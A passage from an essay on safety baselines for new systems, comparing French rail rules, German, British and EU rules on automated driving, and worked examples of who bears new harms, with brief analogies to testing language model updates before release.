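The baseline also gets stricter as good practice improves. If current good practice would cut the old trams' pedestrian injuries from 6 to 4, the total to beat is 6 instead of 8, and the new trams, with 7, fail. The EU code is more lenient in this respect, because a model from before July 2025 can remain a reference for years if nobody finds a reason to doubt it.

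A French builder that relies on comparison must also justify that it has found every difference between the new system and the reference system, whereas the EU code covers only differences the developer knows of. The builder needs the French authorities to accept the reference system, and for projects that need authorization, an independent assessor evaluates its case. Relying on a comparison in France therefore doesn't remove outside review, while passing the EU test removes some of it. This may be partly because a tram's components have defined functions that an engineer can list, while nobody can yet list all the differences between two language models, but that difficulty is an argument for more outside testing of models.

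### The positive balance of risks

The German transport minister appointed an Ethics Commission on automated driving in 2016. Its June 2017 report, *Automated and Connected Driving*, sets out 20 rules. One states that licensing an automated system is justifiable only if it promises to reduce harm compared with human driving, which the commission calls a positive balance of risks. Some risk may remain if technology can't remove it. A summary published by iMOVE, an Australian transport research centre, goes further and calls automated driving an ethical imperative if it causes fewer accidents than human drivers do. A duty to replace human drivers is a much stronger requirement than a minimum condition for a licence.

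The commission also set rules that don't depend on total harm. A car must damage property rather than injure a person. In an unavoidable crash, it must not choose its victims by age, sex or health, and its programmers must not offset one victim against another. Yet the licensing rule compares total harm, so it allows a new system that saves many people and kills some who would otherwise have lived. The commission answers that programming to reduce the number of casualties can be acceptable if it lowers the risk to every road user equally, because nobody knows in advance who the victims will be.

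The phrase "human driving" leaves the baseline vague. Suppose human drivers kill 10 people per billion kilometres on average, careful and sober drivers kill 5, and an automated car kills 7. The balance is positive compared with the average driver but negative compared with the careful one. The effect on deaths therefore depends on who switches. If only careful drivers buy automated cars, deaths per billion kilometres they travel rise from 5 to 7.

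Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 uses both baselines. The government must write its safety principles so that automated vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and so that roads in Great Britain are safer with them than without. A car that killed 7 people per billion kilometres would fail the first condition.

A 2022 EU regulation on approving fully automated vehicles requires manufacturers to set their own acceptance criteria, and gives as an example one death per 10 million hours of operation, based on accident data for existing vehicles. This turns the comparison with human drivers into an absolute limit. A fleet of 10,000 vehicles, each driving ten hours a day, would reach 36.5 million hours in a year and could cause three or four deaths within the limit. A manufacturer would need about 30 million hours without a death to show with 95% confidence,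 by driving alone, that the rate was below the limit. Before release, its safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough) therefore has to rely heavily on simulation and on data from less serious accidents.

France applies its rail principle to driverless passenger services on roads. STRMTG's *Principe « GAME » Globalement Au Moins Équivalent* (2025) explains how operators can show that they comply. A software update that makes a driverless bus twice as dangerous can still have a positive balance of risks if the baseline is always human driving, but it fails if the operator must preserve the existing level of safety, as French tram operators must.

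### The person who would have been safe

In a hypothetical city of 10 million people, traffic kills 100 a year. After automated cars replace all the human-driven ones, the number falls to 60. Anywhere from 0 to 60 of these victims could be people who would have lived under the old system, by the bounds used for the ten-prompt example. If there are 25 such people, the change saves 65 people and kills 25 others.

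One of the 25 is a cyclist who dies because an automated car misreads a turn that a human driver would have understood. Her family can accept that total deaths fell and still object, because she was safe before and somebody chose to replace the system that kept her safe. If an update wastes ten hours of one person's time but saves the same person twenty, the gain makes up for the loss, but the cyclist gets nothing from the lives saved elsewhere, so they don't make up for the loss of hers.

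### The reply from total lives saved

Defenders of the change can answer that keeping human drivers also has victims. The 65 people the change saves are just as real as the 25, and if the city kept the old system, their families could complain that a safer one had been available. The old system has no special moral status merely because it came first. Since somebody will have a complaint whatever the city does, it should choose the option with fewer deaths.

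This is a strong reply to anyone who wants to forbid every new harm, because that rule would have led to 40 more deaths a year. But judging by the total alone would also justify a change that saved 65 wealthy car owners and killed 25 people who could never afford to ride in the new cars. Most people would want to know whether the same group kept being harmed for everyone else's safety, which the total doesn't show.

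The reply also assumes that the only choices are the old system and this version of the new one. If the manufacturer could fix the fault with cyclists in a month, the proper comparison is between releasing now and releasing a month later. Because the new system would save 40 lives a year, a month's delay would lead to about three more deaths. If the fault would kill ten cyclists a year and fixing it after release would take a year, waiting is better. If fixing it after release would take only a month, waiting would save less than one cyclist and lead to more than three other deaths. The yearly totals of 100 and 60 are not enough to make this decision.

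Even if the release was justified, the manufacturer may still owe the cyclist's family something. It could compensate them without admitting that the release was wrong, and a society that gains 40 lives a year can afford the compensation.

### The reply that nobody could have known

A second reply is based on the risks before anyone was hurt. If everyone in the city faced the same risk, the change would have cut each person's chance of dying in traffic from 10 in a million a year to 6 in a million. The cyclist would then have had good reason to accept it, as people accept a vaccine that prevents many deaths and very rarely causes one. Unlike the total, these individual risks give each person a separate reason to accept the change. This reply amounts to per-case dominance in expected harm, with each person as a case.

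It works only if each person's risk falls, and risks are rarely spread so evenly. Suppose everyone in the city walks and rides in cars equally often, and 500,000 people also cycle.

| Deaths a year | Human drivers | Automated cars |
|---|---|---|
| People in cars | 70 | 30 |
| Pedestrians | 20 | 14 |
| Cyclists | 10 | 16 |
| Total | 100 | 60 |

For someone who doesn't cycle, the yearly risk falls from 9 to 4.4 in a million. For a cyclist, it rises from 29 to 36.4 in a million, even after counting the safer car journeys. Nobody knew which cyclists would die, but anyone with these figures could have predicted that cyclists would be at greater risk. A cyclist had no self-interested reason to accept the change, so the reply fails for the person who objected.

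A hazard can grow without making everyone exposed to it worse off. If cyclist deaths rose only to 12, a cyclist's total risk would fall slightly, from 29 to 28.4 in a million, because the risk would fall more in cars and on foot than it would rise on the bicycle. The reply would then hold for most cyclists, but not for one who never rides in a car, whose risk would rise from 22 to 25.4. This outcome would also fall well short of the German commission's condition that the risk should fall equally for every road user.

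Ignorance is also partly a choice. A manufacturer that never tests its cars' safety separately for cyclists, wheelchair users or people in dark clothing can truthfully say it didn't know who would be harmed. If this counted as a defence, manufacturers would have a reason not to test. The reply is therefore fair only after a reasonable search for groups who would be worse off, and what is reasonable depends on how much work the search takes. Running both versions of a language model on the same prompts takes little work, and in the ten-prompt example it would have revealed the dangerous answer about cold medicine before release.

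The reply also gets weaker after release. Once a few crash reports show that the cars misread cyclists' turns, the manufacturer knows who is at risk and why. It may still be right to keep the cars on the road while it works on a repair, but it can no longer claim that nobody could have foreseen the next crash with a cyclist.
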